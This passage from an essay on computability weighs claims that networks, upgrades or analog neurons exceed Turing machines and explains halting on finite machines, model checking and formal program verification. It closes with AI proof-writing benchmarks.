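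Wegner and Eugene Eberbach later added that Turing machines are too weak to describe the Internet, evolution or robots. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) replied in *Are there new models of computation* that a challenger should name a problem that Turing machines cannot decide, or cannot even semi-decide, and show that the new model does better on it. The new model must also be physically possible. They allow it unlimited memory, but do not allow it to rely on completing infinitely many steps. Wegner's examples from 1997, which include driving home, reserving airline seats and keeping a bank balance, do not meet this standard because none of them is a class of yes-or-no questions that Turing machines fail to decide.

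In a paper for the centenary of Turing's birth, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin state that interaction machines can accept arbitrary languages over a given alphabet. A language is any set of strings, so this would include the set of all programs that never halt, which no Turing machine can accept. But there are more languages than programs, because all programs can be listed in order of length, while Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list contains every set of strings. For most languages, then, the program alone cannot determine which strings the machine accepts, and the environment must supply that information.

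Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, claims to prove Wegner's thesis mathematically. Suppose a machine M lists computable functions f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on, each defined for every whole number. The function g(n) = f_n(n) + 1 is also computable, but it differs from each f_n at n, so it is not on the list. Therefore no machine can list all such functions. Ammon concludes that a system that can receive M, construct g and add it to its repertoire exceeds any machine specified in advance.

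The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A single Turing machine can take the description of any M and write a program for the corresponding g. As with HALT and OPPOSITE, the missing function varies from list to list, and no function is missing from all of them. Ammon does not claim that the result refutes Church's or Turing's thesis.

### Computers that people upgrade

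Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann make a more careful case for networks in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*. They start from the fact that people change computers while using them. Their *site machine* is a computer with unlimited permanent memory and ports through which symbols stream in and out forever. An outside agent can switch it off, replace hardware or software, and switch it on again without losing any data. The upgrades are described by a function γ, where γ(t) is whatever the agent installs at time t. In general, γ is non-computable, meaning that no program produces its values.

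Without further limits, the agent could install the answer to whatever question the machine was working on. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann therefore require that an upgrade depend only on the time, not on the input. They also require that its length grow at most polynomially with time, since a very long upgrade could contain the answers to all future questions. Under these two limits the upgrades amount to advice, and they show that site machines compute exactly what *interactive Turing machines with advice* compute. These machines have ports and may look up the advice for the current time or any earlier one. To imitate a site machine, the advice machine keeps a full description of it on its tapes and looks up γ(t) whenever an upgrade is due. A site machine can imitate an advice machine by having the agent deliver each piece of advice as an upgrade.

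Advice of this kind is enough to decide halting. The proof in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, in *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, comes down to a short program:

```
HALTS_WITH_ADVICE(p, x):
    n = the combined length of p and x
    (q, y) = ADVICE(n)
    run p on x and q on y side by side, one step of each at a time
    when q halts:
        return "yes" if p has halted by then, otherwise "no"
```

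ADVICE(n) serves the same purpose as a Busy Beaver number. Among all pairs of a program and an input with combined length n in which the program halts, it is the pair that takes the most steps. To decide whether any other pair of that length halts, one can run both pairs in parallel. If the other pair has not halted by the time ADVICE(n) does, it never will. One string of length n is therefore enough to answer every halting question of that length, but no program can compute ADVICE(n) for all n.

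The *internet machine* is a changing, finite set of site machines that exchange messages. Three functions describe it: one lists the addresses present at each time, another gives the delivery time of each message, and a third, γ, gives the upgrades at each site. All three may be non-computable. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that the internet machine has the same power as a Turing machine with advice, and therefore as a single site machine.

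The extra power cannot come from the wiring, because one upgraded computer without any connections already has all of it. If the three functions are computable, a single Turing machine can compute their values as needed, and the whole internet machine is no more powerful than a fixed network. In the model, the power comes from the non-computable functions, of which the upgrades are the natural example. Nobody has shown that the upgrades people make form a non-computable sequence, and no finite record could show it, since for any finite sequence there is a program that prints it.

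Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann note that if the machines have a bounded lifespan, they can do nothing that ordinary Turing machines cannot. In *Beyond the Turing Limit*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) explain that finitely many updates could be built in beforehand. They also conclude that no one could use such machines to solve a particular undecidable problem. Their theorems describe a network in retrospect, once someone has recorded its upgrades. In *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that the Internet cannot simulate every advice machine, because it cannot guess the advice.

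They still maintain that no classical Turing machine can simulate the Internet. This is right in their sense, but the claim is weaker than it may seem, because a network can be unpredictable without being able to answer any new class of questions. For example, the probability that any program written in advance will print the results of an endless series of fair coin tosses is zero, yet the tosses don't help anyone decide whether a program halts.

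Networks can save time, however. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen analyse an idealised network in which every message arrives after one unit of time and the number of sites may grow exponentially. It can do in polynomial time whatever a single machine with similar advice can do in polynomial memory, and most theorists believe that this includes problems that would take a single machine far longer. Real networks cannot sustain this speedup, because signals travel no faster than light, so the number of computers within reach after t seconds grows at most in proportion to t³.

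### Connections inside a neural network

The same analysis applies to artificial neurons. A *neuromaton* is a finite network of neurons with whole-number weights and thresholds. Each neuron fires only when the weighted sum of its incoming signals reaches its threshold. A network of m neurons therefore has at most 2^m configurations, which makes it a finite-state machine, weaker than a Turing machine. *On the Super-Turing Computational Power of Non-Uniform Families of Neuromata* (Wiedermann 2001) shows that an infinite family of neuromata can compute more than a Turing machine if the family has a separate network for each input length and no algorithm generates the networks. The description of the nth network then serves as advice for inputs of length n.

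Hava Siegelmann studied networks whose neurons hold any value between 0 and 1. In the model that she describes in Siegelmann, in *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, neuron i updates by the rule

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i )

where the x_j are the current values of the neurons, the u_j are inputs, and a_ij, b_ij and c_i are fixed weights. The function σ turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, and leaves the values in between as they are. If the weights are short fractions, these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute, with the digits of the neuron values doing the work of the tape. If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the networks compute more.

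A single weight can store an unlimited number of bits. One encoding writes each bit as a base-4 digit, using 1 for a 0 and 3 for a 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 then become the weight w = 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375 in decimal. The network reads the first bit by computing σ(4w − 2) = σ(1.4375) = 1. Subtracting the digit 3 from 4w leaves 0.4375, which encodes the remaining bits, and repeating the process gives 0 and then 1. If the kth bit of a weight recorded whether the kth program halts, the network could decide whether any given program halts by reading bits until it reached the one for that program.

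Critics object that no physical quantity has infinitely many exact digits. Cockshott and Michaelson argue that quantum theory limits how accurately any physical system can represent a real number. Siegelmann answers that the network never needs infinite precision, because a computation of T steps uses only about the first T bits of each weight. She also shows that networks compute more than Turing machines if the precision of their weights keeps growing with new information, or if the weights change over time in a non-computable way.

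This answer addresses the objection about precision but doesn't explain where the bits come from. If a program can compute the digits of a weight, as it can for π/4, a Turing machine can calculate as many digits as it needs and simulate the network. Only non-computable weights add power, and their digits would have to come from something other than a program. In current AI systems, a training program computes all the weights, and each usually takes 32 bits or fewer.

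Siegelmann also holds that any system that can adapt its own program can compute more than a Turing machine. But a universal Turing machine can alter the program it imitates as it runs, because it stores that program as data, and ordinary training changes a network's weights by a computable rule. Her own theorem about changing weights applies only if the changes are non-computable.

### Two provers and a weak verifier

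In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved a theorem that seems to give networks an advantage. It shows that a weak computer can quickly verify that a program halts by querying two powerful machines that share quantum entanglement. Measurements of entangled systems can be more strongly correlated than any prior agreement could make them, but nobody can use them to send a message.

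The weak computer is the *verifier*. It can toss coins, and its running time grows only polynomially with the length of the program p. The two *provers* have unlimited computing power and try to convince the verifier that p halts, but they cannot communicate during questioning. The verifier sends each of them a random question and compares the answers, much as a detective might question two suspects in separate rooms. From the text of p, it can construct a game with these properties:

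- If p halts, the provers have a strategy that always wins.
- If p runs for ever, no strategy wins with probability above 1/2.

If p runs forever, the provers have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning 20 rounds in a row. MIP* is the class of questions whose yes cases entangled provers can demonstrate in this way, and RE is the class of semi-decidable questions. The theorem is written MIP* = RE because the two classes are the same.

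The record of a halting computation also proves that the program halts, but checking it takes as long as the program ran. In the game, the verifier's time depends on the length of p and not on its running time. The proof relies on a compression method that turns a long game into a short one. The short game is winnable with certainty if the long one was, and no better than half the time if the long one was no better than that. Simplified, the game for p looks like this:

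```
GAME(n):
    the verifier runs p for n steps
    if p has halted, the provers win
    otherwise, play the compressed version of GAME(2^n)
```

Starting from n = 2, the chain runs through 4, 16, 65,536 and 2^65,536, so it soon passes any practical running time and eventually passes every finite one. Entanglement makes the compression possible. The verifier can set tests that the provers pass reliably only if they share a particular entangled state and measure it as instructed, so it can even let them choose its questions. Each level of the chain requires more entanglement than the one before. If p never halts, the chain never ends, and no finite amount of entanglement lets the provers win more than half the time.

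The game does not provide a decider, because the verifier learns little when the provers lose. The program p may run for ever, or the provers may have had too little entanglement or played badly. A decider would also need a game that confirms when a program runs for ever, and no such game exists. An ordinary machine can search through all strategies with more and more entanglement, calculate how often each one wins, and stop when it finds one that wins more than half the time. If a game could confirm every case of running for ever, this search would make those cases semi-decidable, which the halting theorem rules out.

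The provers also need resources that grow with the running time of p. A verifier could quickly check that the record six-state Busy Beaver machine halts, but the provers it would need could not fit into the observable universe.

### What people and experiments can add

Outside input is useful in practice even when it supplies no non-computable function. A program that steers a car does not have to calculate where the other cars will be in ten minutes, because its cameras will show them then. Experiments supply facts that no computation on existing data would produce, such as whether a new drug lowers blood pressure. People also supply the specification, because only a program's users can say what they want from it.

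In mathematics, people mostly contribute faster ways to find proofs. A machine that searches through all proofs will eventually find any proof that exists, but few such searches finish in a lifetime. The bbchallenge collaboration was in effect a network of site machines whose owners kept installing new methods for proving that a Turing machine never halts. These methods settled cases that more running time had not, and a proof checker could confirm each result.

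Theoretical advice has no such check. If someone supplies a program and claims that it is the slowest halting program of 1,000 bits, running it may show that it halts, but not that it is the slowest. Similarly, nothing marks the last increase in the count that SETTLE needs.

Wegner thought that engineers should specify an interactive system by the particular uses it must support, and check its results while it runs as well as testing it beforehand. This advice does not depend on his claim about Turing machines. Engineers can prove some properties of a program even when its input is unpredictable. ECHO's text, for example, is enough to prove that it returns every message unchanged, whatever the environment sends. But a proof about a braking controller can establish only which command it sends for each sensor reading. Whether the car then slows down also depends on the brakes and the road,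 so engineers have to measure it.

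## Real computers have finite memory

The theorems of Turing and Rice concern machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A laptop, a data centre, or all the world's computers joined together has a fixed number of bits at any given moment. That makes it a finite-state machine, for which the halting problem is decidable. This is the strongest technical objection to the argument about AI because, if it holds, premise 1 is false for every computer that anyone could build.

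The search for an odd perfect number illustrates this. Nobody knows whether FIND_ODD_PERFECT halts on a computer with unlimited memory. Suppose instead that the computer stores n in 64 bits and has enough extra room to add up the divisors. When n reaches the largest odd number that fits, adding 2 takes it back to 1, like the mileage counter of an old car, and the program repeats the same search. Ochem and Rao proved that any odd perfect number is above 10^1500, far beyond what 64 bits can hold, so this version of the program runs for ever.

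### A decider for machines with m bits

Let m be the number of bits in a computer that can change while it runs, including its disk, its processor's registers and the record of which instruction comes next. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the computer has at most 2^m configurations. Suppose also that it receives nothing from outside and makes no random choices, so that each configuration determines the next. This program decides whether it halts:

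```
HALTS_FINITE(machine with m bits):
    run the machine and count its steps
    if it halts:
        return "yes"
    if the count reaches 2^m:
        return "no"
```

The "no" is justified because a machine that has taken 2^m steps without halting has passed through 2^m + 1 configurations, including its starting one. Only 2^m different configurations exist, so it must have repeated one. It must then repeat the steps that followed the earlier visit, so it loops forever.

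HALTS_FINITE is an explicit program that works for every m, unlike the table of correct answers that exists for any finite collection of programs.

Correctness is decidable on such machines too, even when input arrives during the run. A checker can start from the initial configuration, follow every permitted input at each step, and mark each configuration it reaches until it finds no new ones. It then has a finite record of everything the machine can do, which it can compare with the specification. On a finite machine, "sorts every list" becomes "sorts every list that fits in memory". SORT_UNTIL is therefore correct on a computer too small to hold a list of a billion items, even if program a halts after a billion steps.

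The OPPOSITE construction does not produce a contradiction here. To analyse a program with m bits of memory, HALTS_FINITE needs about 2m bits, m for a copy of the program's memory and about m for a counter. An OPPOSITE with only m bits would therefore run out of memory while running HALTS_FINITE on itself, before it could do the opposite of the result.

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the theory of verification, quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing called infinite memory essential to his theoretical arguments and described machines such as the ACE, a computer he had designed, as practical versions of his theoretical machines. Finiteness avoids undecidability only when there is a known bound on size, since Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure of any size makes it true.

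### What the decider costs

HALTS_FINITE may have to run for 2^m steps. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI listed the training of xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 2^88.7. If all of that computing had gone into HALTS_FINITE instead, and each operation had advanced the machine by one configuration, which is a generous assumption, it would have been enough to exhaust the configurations of 11 bytes of memory (2^88) but not 12 (2^96).

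| Memory | Configurations | Training runs of 5 × 10^26 operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 bytes | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| 12 bytes | 7.9 × 10^28 | 158 |
| 16 bytes | 3.4 × 10^38 | 7 × 10^11 |
| 64 bytes | 1.3 × 10^154 | 3 × 10^127 |

Each doubling of computing power adds one bit to the amount of memory whose states can all be checked. An unpublished training run a thousand times larger than Grok 4's would add ten bits. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which adds about 2.3 bits a year, or one byte every three and a half years. At that pace, it would take about another 180 years to reach 64 bytes, roughly the length of a short line of text.

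Growth of that kind could not last so long. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom had performed as many operations as Grok 4's training run, together they would have gone through fewer than one in 10^47 of the possible configurations of 64 bytes of memory. The number of possible configurations of an ordinary laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory has about 41 billion digits. Marvin Minsky warned in 1967 that arguments based mainly on the finiteness of such machines may not have much significance.

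The systems that need checking also grow. Doubling a machine's memory squares the number of its configurations, and so does connecting it to another machine of the same size. Doubling the checker's hardware offsets only one added bit of memory, because each bit doubles the number of configurations.

So premise 2 is false for real machines. More hardware makes it possible to answer more halting questions, and for any particular machine some finite amount would be enough. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. If a checker goes through configurations one by one, the number of bits of memory it can handle grows only with the logarithm of its computing power.

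### Whether a better method would be cheaper

Going through configurations one by one is often wasteful. A program that counts from 0 to 2^512 − 1 and then halts passes through every possible value of 64 bytes, yet anyone who reads its code can see that it halts. We might naturally hope for a general method that finds such shortcuts wherever they are needed.

Theorists have ruled this out for one version of the problem, the *bounded halting problem*, which is to decide whether a program p halts on input x within n steps. Running p for n steps always gives the answer, and no method is always much faster. Suppose that, for some fixed n, a program FAST could give the answer in at most n − 2 steps. Replacing HALT with FAST in the program OPPOSITE from the halting proof gives a new program, CONTRARY, which is then run on its own text. If FAST returns "no", CONTRARY stops one step later, within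 the limit. If FAST returns "yes", CONTRARY never stops. FAST is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives a sketch of this kind and notes that it ignores some overhead in running one program inside another.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns dealt with the overhead in 1965, in what theorists now call the *time hierarchy theorem*. For practically any time limit f(n) on inputs of length n, some class of questions has a decider that takes on the order of f(n) × log f(n) steps, but none that takes substantially fewer than f(n). Some decidable classes therefore require exponential time, meaning that the number of steps multiplies as the question gets longer. Bounded halting is one of them if the limit is written in ordinary digits. A limit of 10^24 steps takes only 25 digits to write, but in the worst case any decider must do an amount of work comparable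 to the limit itself. The proof relies on no unproved assumptions.

The proof does not quite apply to machines with a fixed memory. It requires CONTRARY to contain FAST, so if CONTRARY may use only m bits, FAST must also fit into those m bits. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast checker that uses more memory than the machines it checks. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* states that checking even a finite-state machine takes at least as many steps as the machine has configurations, but no one has proved this for machines described by a short program.

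What theorists do know about such machines involves the class PSPACE. A class of questions is in PSPACE if some decider for it needs an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. It is *PSPACE-complete* if, in addition, a polynomial-time decider for it would yield a polynomial-time decider for everything in PSPACE. The essay gives an example with six variables, which also works with two:

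```
A()     = B(true) and B(false)
B(a)    = C(a, true) or C(a, false)
C(a, b) = a differs from b
```

A() returns true because, for every a, there is some b that differs from it. The program has no loops and no recursion, so it always halts. But with 512 variables it would have 513 definitions, and evaluating it in the obvious way could take 2^512 calls of the last one. Finding the results of programs like this is PSPACE-complete. Making an AI system halt by putting a step limit on every loop therefore does not make its answers easy to predict.

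In *Complexity Results for Model Checking*, Cheng (1995) proved that checking finite systems with compact descriptions against specifications in several standard languages is in PSPACE. One of his examples is the Petri net, a diagram of places that hold tokens, with rules for moving the tokens. If each of n places holds at most K tokens, the net has up to (K + 1)^n configurations, though its description may be short. Cheng showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete for these Petri nets.

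The search in his proof does not store a map of all the configurations. If a system can reach a forbidden configuration, it can do so without visiting any configuration twice, because one can cut out the steps between the two visits. The search therefore only has to consider paths of limited length. To test whether configuration X leads to Y within 2^k steps, a checker can try every configuration as a halfway point and test each half with a limit of 2^(k−1) steps, using the same memory for both halves. Checking a machine with 64 bytes this way needs only about 100 kilobytes, but it takes far longer than visiting each of the 10^154 configurations once.

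Nobody has proved that it has to take so long. P is the class of questions with polynomial-time deciders, and nearly all theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, but it remains an open problem. The lower bounds therefore have different standing:

| Question | Worst-case cost | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does p halt on x within a limit of k digits? | Time exponential in k | Proved |
| Does a compactly described machine with m bits halt? | Memory at least proportional to m | Proved |
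| Same question | More than polynomial time | Follows if P ≠ PSPACE, which is unproved |
| Same question | Time exponential in m | Needs a stronger unproved assumption |

Real systems have short descriptions, while most huge systems have none. Philippe Schnoebelen, quoted in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, saw no reason in advance why checkers could not exploit this difference, but the PSPACE-completeness results already apply to systems with short descriptions, so short descriptions do not rule out the worst case. Dividing a system into components does not rule it out either. The essay cites a 2005 result that, under standard assumptions, the difficulty does not stay manageable even when the number of components is small.

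### Symbolic model checking

These results all concern the worst case, and engineers seldom build worst-case systems. *Model checking* automatically compares a finite-state system with a formal specification. Until the late 1980s, model checkers listed each configuration they reached, which limited them to about 10^8 configurations. *Symbolic* model checkers instead store a description of the whole set. For instance, the set of all 64-byte configurations whose first bit is 0 has 2^511 members, but "the first bit is 0" describes it completely.

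The usual form of description is a *binary decision diagram*, or BDD. It resembles a flow chart that tests the bits in a fixed order, branches on each value and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". Branches that continue in the same way share the rest of the chart. For example, the set of 64-byte configurations with an even number of 1s has 2^511 members, but its diagram needs 1,023 decision nodes because it only has to record whether the count so far is even or odd. For a given order of the bits, each set has exactly one such diagram, which makes it easy to tell whether two sets are equal.

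With these diagrams, a checker can find every configuration that a system can reach:

```
REACHABLE(start):
    Z = the set of starting configurations
    repeat:
        N = Z together with everything one step away from Z
        if N = Z:
            return Z
        Z = N
```

Each pass handles all the configurations in Z at once. The loop must end, because Z can only grow and there are finitely many configurations to add. The checker then looks for forbidden configurations in the result.

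Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) tested the approach on a simple processor pipeline in *Symbolic Model Checking*. The circuit reads two numbers from a set of four registers, combines them, and writes the result back to a register three clock cycles later. The specification required, among other things, that the correct result reach the correct register after this delay. They varied the register size from 1 to 12 bits. At 12 bits, the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable configurations, some 300 times the number of operations in Grok 4's training run. For an 8-bit pipeline that computes only "exclusive or", the diagram of the circuit's possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60, a 1980s workstation.

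The method worked because the circuit passes only a fixed number of signals, such as the carry in an addition, from each bit position to the next. Burch and colleagues ordered the diagram to handle one bit position of all the registers at a time, so the diagram grew in proportion to the number of bits, and the checking time grew polynomially. Other researchers later refined symbolic model checking to handle more than 10^120 configurations.

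A small change to the circuit can undo all this. In multiplication, the amount of information that passes between positions is no longer fixed, and Burch and colleagues warn that a pipeline with a multiply instruction would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. They state that their method does not improve the worst case. *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no data structure of polynomial size, BDD or otherwise, can represent the valid starting configurations for all systems and specifications if looking up a configuration is to take polynomial time. That proof must rest on an assumption at least as strong as P ≠ PSPACE, because if the two classes were equal, the system's description together with the specification would be such a data structure.

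## How particular programs are proved correct

Engineers also prove programs correct without assuming any limit on memory. The halting theorem allows this because it concerns a checker that must answer "yes" or "no" about every program. To get one correct program, such as a braking controller, engineers can use a checker that sometimes gives no answer, write the program in a language that excludes endless loops, or supply a proof along with the program.

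### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

A *sound checker* never approves an incorrect program, but it may reject correct ones or answer "unknown". A checker that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless, so a sound checker's usefulness depends on how many real programs it approves.

Consider a checker that looks for division by zero in programs on whole numbers, and that keeps track only of whether each value is positive, negative or zero:

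```
SAFE(x):
    y = x × x + 1
    return 100 / y
```

The checker has no information about x, but it has a rule that a number times itself is never negative, and another that adding 1 to such a number gives a positive number. So y is positive and the division is safe for every x. If the first line were y = x × x − x + 1, y would still never be zero, but the checker would return "unknown". Its rules can't determine the sign of the result when it subtracts a number of unknown sign.

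A programmer can add a rule for this case, but no set of rules covers every safe program. A program that runs program a on input i and then divides by zero is safe exactly when a runs forever on i. A sound checker that approved every safe program would therefore confirm every case in which a program runs forever, which no procedure can do.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the general theory of such checkers, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. In 2003 Astrée, a checker based on this theory, showed that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of C, contains no division by zero, arithmetic overflow or similar error. Astrée's designers had fitted its rules to the way engineers write control software.

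### Languages in which every program terminates

Language designers can leave out whatever allows a program to run for ever. Suppose that the only loop in a language is "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, and that no function may call itself:

```
POWER(b, n):
    r = 1
    repeat n times:
        r = r × b
    return r
```

POWER ends for every b and every whole number n, and so does any other program in the language, however deeply its loops are nested.

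However, no such language can express its own interpreter. Suppose the language had a program EVAL(p, x) that returned the result of running any of the language's programs p on x. Then D(p) = EVAL(p, p) + 1 would also be in the language. If D were run on its own text, it would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible for a program that finishes. Few applications need such an interpreter, so the restriction matters less in practice than it may seem to.

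Guaranteed termination does not make correctness decidable, however. SORT_UNTIL, which sorts short lists correctly and may fail on long ones, can be written in this restricted language. It needs only bounded loops, because it runs program a for as many steps as its list has items. Whether a program sorts every list is therefore undecidable even in this language.

### Ranking functions

Most languages do allow open-ended loops. To prove that one of them ends, a programmer can look for a *ranking function*, a whole number calculated from the program's variables that never goes below zero and falls on every pass. Turing described the idea in a 1949 talk on checking large programs. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor is a simple case:

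```
GCD(a, b):
    while b > 0:
        replace a by b, and b by the remainder of a divided by b
    return a
```

Here b is a ranking function, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor. A whole number cannot keep decreasing forever without going below zero, so the loop ends for all a and b. For 48 and 18, b takes the values 18, 12, 6 and 0, and the program returns 6.

Some programming languages let the programmer write the ranking function into the program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) includes a function that converts a list of binary digits into a number by handling the first digit and calling itself on the rest. The programmer adds a note that the length of the list decreases with each call, and the verifier checks that it does.

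Sometimes a loop ends even though no single obvious number falls on every pass. For example, a loop might act on a bag of pounds and pennies, each time either removing a penny or swapping a pound for any finite number of pennies. The number of coins can rise a great deal, but the loop still ends because each pass either reduces the number of pounds, or leaves it the same and reduces the number of pennies, and this cannot go on for ever.

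Every loop that always ends has a ranking function, which is the number of passes still to come. But that function can't be used to prove that the loop ends, because one must already know that the number is finite. Programs can find usable ranking functions for many loops, though not for all. A language model can predict, without finding a ranking function, that a loop will end, but the prediction is not a proof.

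### Writing the program and the proof together

A ranking function shows that a program finishes, not that its answer is right. For that, programmers use a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate it with a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and looks roughly like this:

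```
SUM(n), where n is at least 0:
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while i < n:
        invariant: i ≤ n and s = i × (i + 1) / 2
        i = i + 1
        s = s + i
    return s
```

The specification requires that the result be n × (n + 1) / 2. The proof has four steps:

1. Before the loop, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. Each pass adds i + 1 to s. Since i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, the invariant also holds for the new i. The loop runs only while i < n, so i never exceeds n.
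3. The quantity n − i falls by 1 on each pass, so the loop ends.
4. When it ends, i = n, and the invariant then states that s = n(n + 1)/2.

Together these steps establish total correctness for infinitely many inputs. The verifier does the algebra, but someone has to supply the invariant.

How a program is written affects how hard it is to prove correct. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs that find the largest item in a non-empty list. One compares the first item with the largest of the rest, which it finds by calling itself. Its proof follows the same pattern, because if the claim holds for the rest of the list, a single comparison extends it to the whole list. The other goes through the list, keeping track of the largest item so far. It is shorter, but its proof needs a more general statement about every possible starting value, and that statement is not in the specification.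 Edsger Dijkstra argued in the 1970s that for this reason programmers should develop a program and its proof together.

Verification tools divide the work between programmer and machine in different ways. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a set of test problems on classical algorithms, covers Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes invariants and an automatic solver fills in the logic between them. In Lean, the programmer writes a script that guides how a complete formal proof is built, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The automatic solver saves labour, but it may run out of time, which amounts to an "unknown".

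### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof checker tests whether each line of a finished proof follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. The proof has finitely many lines, so the checker always finishes. A user who trusts the checker does not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

Finding a proof is only semi-decidable, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if the statement has none, and no program can calculate in advance when to stop. If a program could compute a limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof, checking every text up to that length would decide whether the statement is provable, and that would be enough to decide whether programs halt.

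More computing power helps the search by allowing more attempts, and failed attempts do no harm because the checker rejects them. A language model that found a proof only once in 10,000 independent attempts, on average, would have about a 92% chance of finding one in 25,600 attempts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that the system Goedel-Prover made up to that many attempts on its hardest problems.

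Error messages from the checker make later attempts better than blind guesses. Breen and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 20 rounds of feedback on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with the invariants and other hints removed. Its success rate rose from 68.5% on a single attempt to 92.7%, with most of the gain in the first five rounds. Scale therefore improves verification by shortening the search for proofs that exist.

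### The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Two projects from the 2000s showed that such proofs are possible for software that people use. One was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. The code therefore never crashes, loops forever or writes past the end of a buffer.

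The proof took about 20 person-years, including developing tools and methods. It has some 200,000 lines of proof script, or about 23 for each line of C, well above the 3 to 10 that Tan gives as common in published projects. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some versions of the kernel and added proofs of security properties.

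CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved in Coq that any translation it produces behaves as the definition of C permits for the original program. The guarantee does not cover programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as those that read outside an array. By 2009 the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq.

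In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other C compilers on millions of randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler, but those in CompCert were in parts that its proof did not yet cover. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) cites seL4 and CompCert as evidence that verified systems can be practical, but adds that the effort required for such proofs has prevented their wide use.

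### An argument that arithmetic rules out verification

Both systems do arithmetic, so they seem to count against the claim in Symons and Horner (2019), *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, that no software required to implement arithmetic can be completely verified. The paper holds that this would be true even if the halting problem were solvable.

Part of its case concerns testing. A program of 1,000 lines with a two-way branch every ten lines has 2^100 possible paths, or about 10^30. At one path a second, testing them all would take trillions of times the age of the universe. This is a good argument against exhaustive testing, but a proof need not check the paths one by one. For example, a program with 100 if-statements in a row, each of which may add 1 to a counter that starts at 0, also has 2^100 paths. Yet the invariant "after k statements the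 counter is at most k" can be proved with only one small check per statement.

The main argument comes from logic. A *model* of a set of axioms is any structure in which the axioms are true. The usual axioms for addition and multiplication have infinitely many models, some of which contain "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Symons and Horner require a verifier to match every model of the specification with a model of the program. They hold that each match is a separate action that takes at least some minimum time, so the task would never end.

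Any statement that follows from the axioms is true in every model of those axioms, so one finite proof covers infinitely many models, with no need to check them individually. The four-step proof for SUM is an example.

Symons and Horner also anticipate the objection that engineers care only about the ordinary numbers. They reply that Gödel's theorem still yields infinitely many different models, since one can add either an unprovable statement or its negation to the axioms. This reply fails because the statement is either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so only one of the two additions can describe them. Symons and Horner are still right that there is no general solution, since Rice's theorem rules one out, but their argument does not show that particular programs which do arithmetic are unverifiable.

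### Verified code written by AI

Proofs have quickly become easier to write since 2025. Bursuc and colleagues coined the term *vericoding* for having a language model write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. In September 2025 they published 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed their checks for format and quality. They tested nine models, usually with five attempts per task. The success rates they emphasise are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, but these count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single models, both released in August 2025, had lower success rates.

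| Evaluation | Language and tasks | Best single system | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Dafny, about 2,330 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% |
| Same | Verus, 2,166 | GPT-5 | 30.9% |
| Same | Lean, 2,361 | GPT-5 | 17.9% |
| Breen and colleagues, June 2026 | Dafny, 250 competition problems | AxDafny | 56.4% |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | Lean, 189 textbook-style problems (Verina) | GPT-5.5 with P³ | 77.2% |
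| Same | Lean, 77 classical algorithms (AlgoVeri) | Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ | 48.1% |
| Same | Lean, 108 tasks from real software libraries | Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ | 22.2% |

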